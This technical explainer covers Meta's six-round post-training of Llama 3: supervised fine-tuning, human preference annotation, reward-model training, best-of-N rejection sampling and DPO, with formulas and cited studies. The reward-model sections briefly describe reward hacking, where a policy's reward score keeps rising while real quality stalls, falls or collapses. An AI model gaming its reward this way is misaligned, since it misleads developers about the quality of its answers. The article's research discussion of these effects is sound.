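# Llama 3's post-training: six rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO

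## Background: the Llama 3 models and one round of post-training

Llama 3 is a family of large language models that Meta released in 2024 with openly downloadable weights. Meta trained each model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a body of text, which was 15.6 trillion tokens long for the largest model. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes both stages. Post-training was essentially one loop, which Meta ran six times. In each round, people compared answers from the current models. Meta trained a scoring model on those comparisons, used it to pick the best of many machine-written answers, and trained the language model to imitate the picks. A further step, direct preference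 optimization (DPO), trained the model on the comparisons themselves, replacing the reinforcement learning used in earlier methods.

The name Llama 3 covers two releases. The first, on 18 April 2024, consisted of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), usually written 8B and 70B (Meta, 2024). Meta trained these models on sequences of 8,192 tokens and intended them for use in English. Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July with new 8B and 70B models and a 405B model. According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), the new models support eight languages and take in up to 128,000 tokens at a time. Every size comes as a base model, which has only gone through pre-training, and as an "Instruct" model, which has also gone through post-training.

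The paper shortens "Llama 3.1" to "Llama 3" throughout, which makes it easy to confuse the July models with the April ones. All its results are for the July models, and its description of the training procedure applies to the 405B unless otherwise noted. The April models were trained with a somewhat different recipe, which still included the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

### What a pre-trained model can and cannot do

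A pre-trained model continues text, which is enough for many useful tasks. For example, someone who wants a translation can type three English sentences with their French versions, then a fourth English sentence, and let the model continue with the French. The model is less reliable when people simply ask for what they want.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida that year, an executive order on faith-based organizations, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from the same base, answers in two sentences and stops. The base model could therefore already produce the fact before post-training,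 but it had no tendency to treat the prompt as a question from someone who wants an answer.

Older failures look worse. In an example reprinted by Jurafsky and Martin (2025) in *Post-training*, an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a plausible guess at what comes next on a web page, because such requests do come in lists, but it is useless as an answer.

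In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI post-trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Careful prompting therefore provides some of the benefit of post-training, but far from all of it. The raters even preferred a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion.

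There is some disagreement about how much of the final assistant's ability was already present in the base model. Lambert has argued for an "elicitation" view, in which post-training mostly draws out abilities learned in pre-training, though he now thinks this holds only for lighter recipes than those used for frontier models. Meta's account of Llama 3 has elements of both positions. It credits post-training with adding tool use outright and with strong gains in coding and reasoning.

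### The basic terms

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct remedy for a model that will not answer. The developer collects prompts with good answers and goes on training the model to predict the next token, but now on those answers. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

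Meta masks the loss on the prompt tokens, so the model is trained to write only the answer and not the user's side of the conversation. Models wrote most of the answers used in Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning, though "supervised" may suggest that people did.

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Here the policy is the language model with weights $\theta$, treated as a probability distribution over the answers it could give to a prompt. Sampling from the policy means having the model write an answer, and two samples for the same prompt will usually differ.

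SFT needs a person or a model to produce a good answer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that judging is easier than producing, because a person can have an opinion about a result without knowing how to achieve it. Preference pairs therefore rely on judging. Each pair consists of one prompt and two answers, where an annotator has preferred one (the chosen answer) to the other (the rejected answer). A pair also shows the model an answer to avoid, which an SFT example cannot do.

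People cannot compare every answer a model might write, so developers train a reward model to do it. This is a language model with a different output layer, which produces a single number for a given prompt and answer. It is trained on preference pairs to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard way of using such a score in reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then the adjusted policy writes again. In language-model training the quantity to maximize is

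$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of training prompts. The second term is a penalty. It measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets how much the movement costs. Without the penalty, the policy can wander off to answers that exploit some flaw in the reward model and score very well while people dislike them.

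PPO learns from on-policy data, meaning answers that the model being trained has just written. Lambert explains that in reinforcement learning, the term strictly requires data from exactly the current policy. He adds that people who work on preference training use it more loosely, to include answers from the same version of the model, such as the SFT checkpoint before any preference training. Llama 3's comparisons are on-policy at most in a loose sense, since they involve answers from the best models of earlier rounds.

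### The chat format

The model receives a conversation as one string of tokens, so Llama 3 uses special tokens to mark who is speaking and to whom. Header tokens enclose a role name at the start of each message. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation lists four roles: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the human, "assistant" for the model, and "ipython" for tool results. Termination tokens end the messages. An end-of-turn token means the assistant has finished and the human may speak, while an end-of-message token means the assistant has paused for a tool's result and will continue afterwards. The model only writes the tool call, and outside software runs the tool. Meta needed the end-of-message token because an assistant with tools may send several messages, to different destinations, within a single turn.

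Suppose a landlord types, "Write my tenants a two-sentence note: the water will be off on Tuesday from nine to noon." The model receives a start marker, the system message under its header, an end-of-turn token, a user header, the landlord's request, another end-of-turn token, and an assistant header with nothing after it. Once the model has trained on enough strings in this format, the most probable continuation is a reply. In that sense the assistant is still a text predictor. The base models have no prompt format, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, and continue whatever text they receive.

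### Llama 2's recipe

Most of Llama 3's post-training loop comes from *Llama 2* (2023). InstructGPT had set the pattern of SFT on human-written answers, then training a reward model, then PPO. Meta also began Llama 2's post-training with SFT, but stopped collecting annotations at 27,540 after noticing that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators'. It then gathered more than a million human comparisons between answers in weekly batches and used them to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. As the batches came in, Meta trained successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It relied mainly on rejection sampling, which means drawing several answers to each prompt from the most recent model, keeping the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuning on the kept answers. Until RLHF-V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. After that, it also applied PPO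 to the rejection-sampling checkpoint before sampling again. Meta sampled answers only from the 70B model and fine-tuned the smaller models on them.

### One round of Llama 3, step by step

Llama 3 keeps the successive rounds and the rejection sampling, and puts DPO in the place of PPO. A round takes in and gives out the following:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Prompts; several current models | Preference pairs, some with an edited third answer |
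| Reward model | Pre-trained checkpoint; all preference data so far | A model that scores answers |
| Rejection sampling | The annotators' prompts; the best chat model so far; the reward model | One selected answer per prompt |
| SFT | Pre-trained checkpoint; selected answers and other examples | A model that answers in the chat format |
| DPO | The SFT model; the newest preference pairs | A model closer to the annotators' preferences |
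| Averaging | Several trained variants of a model | One model |

Within a round, rejection sampling has to come before SFT, because in the paper the sampled answers are part of the SFT training data. Meta's July release post lists SFT first.

An annotator types the landlord's request, and two different models answer it. Answer A gives the day and the hours in two sentences. Answer B has a subject line, a greeting and five sentences of apology. The annotator prefers A and rates how strongly on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Here the rating is "significantly better", because B ignores the two-sentence limit. Meta trains only on pairs rated in the top two levels. After rating the pair, the annotator may also improve A, for example by adding a reminder to fill a kettle beforehand. This gives three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and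 rejected.

All three go into the reward model's training data. One example about a water supply is of little use by itself. The hope is that, after training on a great many such examples, the model's scores will reflect general rules, such as that an answer is worse if it exceeds a stated length.

Meta then gives the same prompt to the best chat model so far, which writes between 10 and 30 new answers. Suppose it writes 20, of which several are three sentences long and one gives the day as Thursday. The reward model scores all 20, and Meta keeps only the highest-scoring one. That answer may still be wrong. If the reward model gives more weight to a friendly tone than to the right day, the note that says Thursday can get the top score.

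The selected note becomes an SFT target, alongside synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated material. The model is now trained to imitate a note that one model wrote and another chose, and that the annotator never saw. According to the paper's wording, this fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained checkpoint rather than from the previous round's assistant.

The DPO step uses the annotator's judgment again, this time to train the policy directly. DPO takes the original pair and changes the weights so that A becomes more probable relative to B, measured against a frozen reference model. It needs no reward model score and no newly generated answers. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe Llama 3's reward model as only a filter. It determines which answers enter the SFT data, whereas in PPO its score would drive every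 update to the policy.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta averages models at every training stage, including the reward model stage. Meta trains several variants with different data or settings, then takes the mean of their weights. One DPO variant might sign the landlord's note with a placeholder name and another might leave it unsigned, and the way to find out which the averaged model does is to sample from it. After each round, Meta has annotators evaluate several models again, with harder prompts as the answers improve.

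## Human preference data and the reward model

Llama 3's annotators held multi-turn conversations with the models and compared two answers at every turn. Meta then split each conversation into separate examples, one per turn.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes its annotation process for preference data as similar to Llama 2's. Annotators rate how strongly they prefer one response over another on a four-level scale: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". The lowest grade in *Llama 2* was "negligibly better / unsure", while Llama 3's does not include "unsure".

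The two models behind a comparison may differ in their data mix and in how Meta aligned them, so one may be much stronger at code, for example. Two samples from a single model often share a mistake, and comparing them then gives no information about that mistake. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for both Llama 2 and Llama 3, told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that Meta trained experts in code, reasoning and multilinguality partly to collect better annotation. A possible drawback is that the models also differ in style, so an annotator may be choosing between styles.

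Annotators who improve the chosen answer either edit it themselves or give the model feedback and have it revise the answer. Scialom called the method "teacher critic" and used coding as an example. If both programs are very bad, picking one only shows which is less bad, so the annotator corrects the better one to give the model a good example to learn from. Meta does not say what share of the comparisons included an edit.

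Meta used harder prompts in later rounds to target areas where the models lagged. Llama 2 had shown the need for them. Meta collected that model's comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and the share of near-ties rose dramatically from early to late batches while the share of strong preferences fell. Annotators were increasingly comparing two good answers, even though Meta had asked them to start with simple prompts and move to harder ones. The reward model's scores for sampled answers fell over the batches, which suggests that the prompts were getting harder.

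### What the comparisons covered

Meta published these statistics for the Llama 3 preference data:

| Category | Share of comparisons | Tokens in prompt | Tokens in answer | Tokens per example | Turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 36.4 | 271.2 | 1,000.4 | 4.1 |
| Coding | 6.93% | 113.8 | 462.9 | 1,621.0 | 3.2 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 46.6 | 129.9 | 707.7 | 1.6 |
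| Multilingual | 5.19% | 77.1 | 420.9 | 1,299.4 | 1.8 |
| All | 100% | 44.5 | 284.0 | 1,041.6 | 3.8 |

More than four fifths of the comparisons are in general English, a category that includes knowledge questions and precise instruction following. The reward model therefore learned mostly from opinions about English conversation and had far fewer examples of code or Hindi answers to learn from. The imbalance matters less for code and mathematics, where developers can also run a program or check a final answer.

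The preference examples average 3.8 turns and 1,042 tokens. The latest prompt and one answer account for about 329 of those tokens, and the other 713 or so are earlier dialogue. To score such an answer well, the reward model has to consider what the user asked for several messages earlier.

The table gives percentages but no total, so the number of comparisons used for Llama 3 is unknown. Llama 2 had 1,418,091 comparisons, with prompts averaging 31.4 tokens and answers averaging 234.1. Meta takes Llama 3's longer prompts and answers as a sign of more complex tasks. Token counts understate the increase in length, because Llama 3's larger vocabulary fits more text into the same number of tokens. But length is a loose measure of difficulty, because models can write longer answers without being asked harder questions. Over Llama 2's 14 batches, the average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens while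 prompt length showed no steady trend.

### Why Meta paid for comparisons

Scialom originally planned to spend most of Llama 2's multimillion-dollar annotation budget on written answers. He meant to buy 100,000 more, plus some preference data because everyone else was collecting it. A few weeks in, an evaluation showed that the model's answers were already better than the annotators' most of the time. He suspected that the annotators were bad, but after looking at the answers he concluded that the model was good. The *Llama 2* paper makes the more restrained claim, based on a manual check of 180 examples, that the model's answers were often about as good as the annotators'.

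Scialom argues that a model trained to imitate doctors will learn to make their occasional bad diagnoses as well as their good ones. But a doctor who sees two diagnoses side by side can easily say which is better, and training on those choices moves the model away from the bad ones. Scialom thinks this can even make a model more skilled than its annotators. For example, he says he is terrible at writing a haiku about language models but can tell which of two he prefers.

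When asked how much of the improvement in post-training came from preference annotation and how much from written answers, Scialom replied "100% to RLHF", meaning reinforcement learning from human feedback, a label he uses for preference training in general. Llama 3 still needed supervised fine-tuning, but Meta took the answers for the first Llama 3 chat model from Llama 2, and Scialom said almost none were written by humans. In his experience, preferences generally gave better results even for code, where correctness can be checked and he would have expected written answers to work better. Preferences were also cheaper and easier to collect. Asked whether he now knew how much annotation was enough, he said only that the gains were "not plateauing yet".

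The argument is strongest where people can recognize quality they could not produce, and weaker where they cannot check what they are reading. For example, someone who cannot follow a proof is not much help in choosing between two proofs. Annotators' choices also reflect their tastes. When Meta compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT on factual questions, it found cases where both answers were correct and annotators preferred Llama 2's for its style.

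Meta has not published what the Llama 3 comparisons cost. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimated that Meta likely spent "$10-20 million plus" on preference data. He made this estimate as an outsider, from the Llama 2 numbers and rumors. It covers only the final model and may leave out much of the experimentation. If Llama 3 used as many comparisons as Llama 2, the range would be roughly $7 to $14 per comparison. Lambert adds that a lab may not be able to reuse such data for another model. His former team at Hugging Face tried to reuse a small paid dataset and failed.

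### From choices to scores

The annotators supplied choices, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_c)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_c)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

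Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r_\theta$ the reward model's score. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on post-training, derives the loss from this formula. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_\theta(x,y_c)}$ gives the sigmoid function $\sigma$ on the right. Training should make the observed choices as probable as possible, so one takes the logarithm and flips the sign to get a quantity to minimize:

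$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the landlord's two-sentence note a score of 1.2 and the long apologetic version −0.3. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. The loss would be 0.69 if the scores were equal and 1.70 if they were reversed. Adding ten points to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly make scores for different prompts comparable.

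Adding an edited answer to the chosen and rejected ones gives three pairs instead of one. If the version with the reminder about the kettle scores 2.0, it is 0.8 above the chosen note and 2.3 above the rejected one, and the losses for those pairs are 0.37 and 0.10. InstructGPT averaged the loss over all the pairs from one prompt, which would give about 0.22 for these three pairs. Meta states the ranking of the three answers but gives no formula for combining them.

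This loss treats every pair alike, whether the annotator found the chosen answer significantly or only slightly better. Llama 2 used the grades by subtracting a margin $m$, larger for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r) - m\big).$$

With a margin of 1, the landlord's gap of 1.5 counts as only 0.5, and the loss rises from 0.20 to about 0.47. The scores would have to be 2.5 apart to bring it back to 0.20. The push on the scores at this point is also about twice as strong as without the margin. Meta tested two sets of margins on Llama 2's helpfulness reward model and measured how often it scored the chosen answer higher, in percent:

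| Margins, from strongest to weakest grade | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margin added half a point on average. It also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and Meta warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution.

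For Llama 3, Meta dropped the margin because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling", though the paper gives no figures. Plausibly, with enough pairs, the reward model can learn from the answers which differences matter most. Meta's filtering may also have made the margin less useful, because it trained Llama 3's reward model only on the two strongest grades, for which the smaller set of margins had nearly equal values, 1 and 2/3. Lambert notes that using the strength of preferences has not become standard practice, and in experiments for *Skywork-Reward* (2024) the plain loss consistently beat the alternatives.

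### How Meta trained the reward model

Llama 2's reward models started from chat model checkpoints. Meta did this to give them the chat model's knowledge, because a reward model without it might favor hallucinations. Llama 3's reward model starts from the pre-trained checkpoint instead, and Meta does not explain the change. Starting there keeps the reward model from inheriting a particular chat model's habits, but it may lack abilities that only post-training adds. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models trained from two chat models that both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base. Their results differed, and abilities gained in post-training appeared to carry over to the reward model.

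In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the newest batches for DPO. New comparisons are necessary because Meta found with Llama 2 that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on answers from a newer chat model. Keeping the old comparisons also makes sense because Meta had already paid for them, and the accuracy of Llama 2's reward models was still rising with more data when collection ended. The danger is that many of the old pairs concern mistakes that the current models no longer make.

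The accuracy of Llama 2's final helpfulness reward model shows why Meta left out the "slightly better" and "marginally better" pairs. On its own test set, the model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs and 67.5% of the "better" ones, but on only 60.9% and 54.7% of the two weaker grades, where chance is 50%. The annotators also agreed less with each other on close pairs, so some of those labels are close to random. But the filter discards comparisons that Meta has paid for, and it removes more of each new batch if near-ties become more common as models improve, as they did with Llama 2. It also removes examples that could train the reward model to make fine distinctions. In rejection sampling, the reward model picks the best of 10 to 30 answers from one good chat model, and many of them will be close in quality.

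The last choice saves computation. The usual method puts the prompt and each answer in a separate row. Meta put the prompt and all its answers in one row, so the model processes the earlier dialogue only once. At the average lengths in the table, two separate rows total about 2,083 tokens and one shared row about 1,326, a saving of 36%. Adding an edited answer raises the saving to about 48%.

Meta calls packing the answers together an approximation to scoring them separately. An ordinary language model processes later text using earlier text, so the second answer's score could depend on the first answer. Meta does not say whether it prevented this. It shuffled the answers because, if the best one always came first, the reward model could learn to give a high score to whatever came first. In Meta's tests, packing made training more efficient without reducing accuracy, though the paper reports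 no numbers.

### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

The Llama 2 paper argued that, other things being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model. Later work is less optimistic. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy it helps produce. The size of this gap depends heavily on how the developer uses the reward model's scores.

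Malik and colleagues tested reward models both for choosing among sampled answers and for training with PPO. In the first test, one model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. In the second test, they used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a version trained with DPO reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 brought PPO to roughly the DPO level, so higher accuracy in that range made almost no difference. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they had been built on a different post-trained model from the policy.

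*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. PPO and related algorithms learn from differences between the scores of answers that the policy is likely to write. If a reward model ranks three answers perfectly but scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the policy has very little to learn from and improves slowly. In one experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter model improved more slowly when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were squeezed together in this way than with reward models that ranked only about 60 to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. Squeezing the scores makes no difference when the task is to pick the best answer, because the ranking stays the same.

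It also matters which answers are used to measure a reward model's accuracy. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on comparisons of the policy's own answers, and another only on comparisons of answers from an existing dataset. The second was more accurate on the dataset's answers (76% against 63%) but less accurate on the policy's own (59% against 66%). Reward models of the second kind worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises while quality stalls or falls. This supports Meta's practice of collecting new comparisons from its latest models in every round.

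Better measures of accuracy have so far helped only a little. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that some errors are harmless, such as a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes. An undeserved low score for a mediocre answer can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. They adjusted the accuracy measure to account for this and tested it with 13 reward models and four small language models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than plain accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Both this study and that of Razin and colleagues used another reward model as a substitute for human judgment.

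A reward model can also reach the right verdict for unsound reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. But when the researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, one policy kept improving and the other collapsed, even as its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, the reward model behind the collapse gave unsound reasons, such as preferring a consoling reply because it has bullet points, for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other.

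Most of these failures occurred in reinforcement learning, whereas Meta used its reward model to select answers, where accuracy is a much better guide to a reward model's usefulness. The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy. Selection in Llama 3 also goes further than in the test with 16 answers, because the selected answers become training data for the next model. If the reward model favored bullet points too much, the chat model would learn to overuse them, and this could happen again in the next round unless the new comparisons corrected the reward model.

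## Rejection sampling: choosing the best of 10 to 30 answers

Rejection sampling is how the reward model's scores reach the language model. Meta runs this procedure on each prompt $x$ from the annotation collection:

1. Choose a model to sample from. This is usually the best checkpoint of the previous round, but it can be the best one for a particular capability.
2. In later rounds, put a system prompt before the conversation.
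3. Sample $K$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$, where $K$ is typically between 10 and 30.
4. Score every answer with the reward model.
5. Add the prompt and the highest-scoring answer, $y^* = \arg\max_{y_k} r(x, y_k)$, to the SFT data, and discard the rest.

The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing from a simple distribution and accepting only some of the draws, so that the accepted ones follow a more complicated distribution. Meta's procedure has no threshold for acceptance and keeps the best answer to each prompt, even if that answer is bad. When developers use the same selection to improve a finished model's answers, without fine-tuning, they call it best-of-N sampling.

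An alternative is to pool the answers to all prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones overall. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers each. Keeping the top five overall gives one prompt two training answers and leaves another with none, because its best answer scored only 0.6. Pooling favors easy prompts, and scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Lambert suggests a sampling temperature of 0.7 to 1.0, since the answers have to differ for the choice to matter, and a higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely. Meta doesn't give a general temperature setting.

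The system prompts steer the sampled answers towards a desired tone, style or format, which may differ between capabilities. Selection alone cannot do this reliably, because if all 20 versions of the landlord's note open with a cheerful greeting, the reward model has no plain version to choose. An instruction to write plainly makes plain versions more likely. Meta does not say whether it removed these instructions before fine-tuning. If it did, the model would learn to write plainly by default rather than only when told to.

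### What selection does mathematically

Suppose the scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. Let $U$ be an answer's quantile, meaning the share of the sampling model's answers that score lower. For a random answer, $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $K$ answers falls below a quantile $t$ only if all $K$ do, which has probability $t^K$. Its density is therefore $Kt^{K-1}$, and its average is

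$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\max}] = \int_0^1 t \cdot K t^{K-1}\, dt = \frac{K}{K+1}.$$

This is also the probability that the selected answer outscores a fresh answer from the same model.

The density also gives the KL divergence, which measures how far selection moves the distribution of answers. Selection makes an answer at quantile $u$ more probable by a factor of $Ku^{K-1}$, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers:

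$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log K + (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log U_{\max}] = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K},$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\log U_{\max}] = -1/K$. The unit is the nat, since the logarithm is natural.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one takes. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. For $K=30$, their bound on the error is 1,740 times the probability of the most likely answer, which is negligible for most paragraphs but not for a one-word answer.

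The last column of this table adds the assumption that the scores follow a normal distribution:

| Answers sampled | Average quantile of the best | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Average score of the best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 2.05 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 0.968 | 2.43 | 2.04 |
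| 100 | 0.990 | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 3.24 |

Returns diminish quickly. A second answer raises the average quantile of the best answer by 1/6, an eleventh by 1/132 and a thirty-first by 1/992. Thirty answers take three times as much compute to generate as 10 and add half a standard deviation to the best score. Adding another half would take about 100 answers in total. Meta does not report how it chose its range, but each extra answer adds little within it.

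### When the highest score is not the best answer

The table shows only the reward model's scores, but people care about quality. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. With $K=30$, the selected answer's quality is on average 1.44 standard deviations above the mean, while its score is above the mean by twice that amount. Selection still helps, and under these assumptions the expected quality keeps rising as $K$ grows.

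Real reward models can behave worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. They replaced human judgment with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they selected harder against a small model's scores, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-N followed

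$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. They chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

For Meta's 10 to 30 answers, $d$ is between 1.18 and 1.56, while for 60,000 answers it is about 3.2. One round of rejection sampling is therefore a fairly small change, but rounds can compound. If a model learned to imitate the best of 30 perfectly, and Meta then took the best of 30 from that model using the same reward model, the result would be the best of 900 from the original. A third round would make it the best of 27,000. Llama 3's rounds compound less than this because Meta trains a new reward model on new comparisons each time and mixes in other data.

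How many answers one can safely choose among depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, D)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $D$ the allowed KL divergence. The paper tests the dependence on $M$ with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The formula fit well, though for the smallest reward model $\log M$ without the square root fit almost equally well. If Llama 3 had as many comparisons as Llama 2, $\log M$ would be about 14, far above the 2.43 nats of KL divergence that choosing the best of 30 answers can use. By this rule, Meta could have chosen among more answers. In the theory, however, $M$ includes only comparisons relevant to the prompt,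 and there may have been few for a prompt in Hindi.

The kind of error matters too. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true quality of the selected answer as

$$V(K) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, K u^{K-1}\, du,$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average quality of answers at score quantile $u$. For $K=30$, half the weight lies in the top 2.3% of scores. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still choose badly, if $Q$ turns down near the top. This happens when large errors are common enough that an extreme score usually reflects an error. Selection then drifts back towards an average answer as $K$ grows. If the errors are also largest for bad answers, it can end up worse than picking at random.

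Gui and colleagues looked for this in public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, close to Meta's 10 to 30. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With one reward model, accuracy peaked when choosing from two programs and was 5.9 points lower when choosing from 32. With three others, picking a program at random was better than choosing by score from any number of programs, and choosing from 32 lowered accuracy by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

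Theorists disagree about how serious the weakness is. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-N degrades once N is too large, and showed accuracy on grade-school mathematics rising and then falling as N grew. They proposed a more cautious selection rule that does not degrade. Block later partly defended best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which measures success by how often people would prefer the selected answer, instead of by its average true reward. By that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the earlier cautious rule can be much worse. The measure suits chat data, where annotators supply only comparisons. But best-of-N can still fail at a badly chosen N, so the result doesn't show that Meta's range of 10 to 30 is a good one.

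Even with a perfect reward model, rejection sampling can only select from the answers the sampling model generates. Huang and colleagues use the term "coverage" for how much probability the model assigns to good answers. If one answer in ten is good, the chance of getting at least one is 65% with 10 samples and 96% with 30. If one in a hundred is good, the chances are 10% and 26%. For the hardest prompts, Meta's procedure therefore often selects the best of 30 bad answers, which becomes a training target unless a later filter removes it.

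### Compared with reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling trains the model only on the chosen answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) says that the model therefore gets no signal about what was wrong with the others, and that repeated rounds can narrow its answers to patterns that the scorer rates highly. Reinforcement learning can also make bad answers less likely, and it draws new samples throughout training.

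Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that rejection sampling came surprisingly close to reinforcement learning in mathematics. They repeatedly sampled four answers per problem from the current model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%. PPO reached 52.5%, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, reached 56.3%. Rejection sampling reached 56.1% when they added two corrections from PPO for answers sampled from a slightly older version of the model. This version learned faster than GRPO at first, but its answers soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

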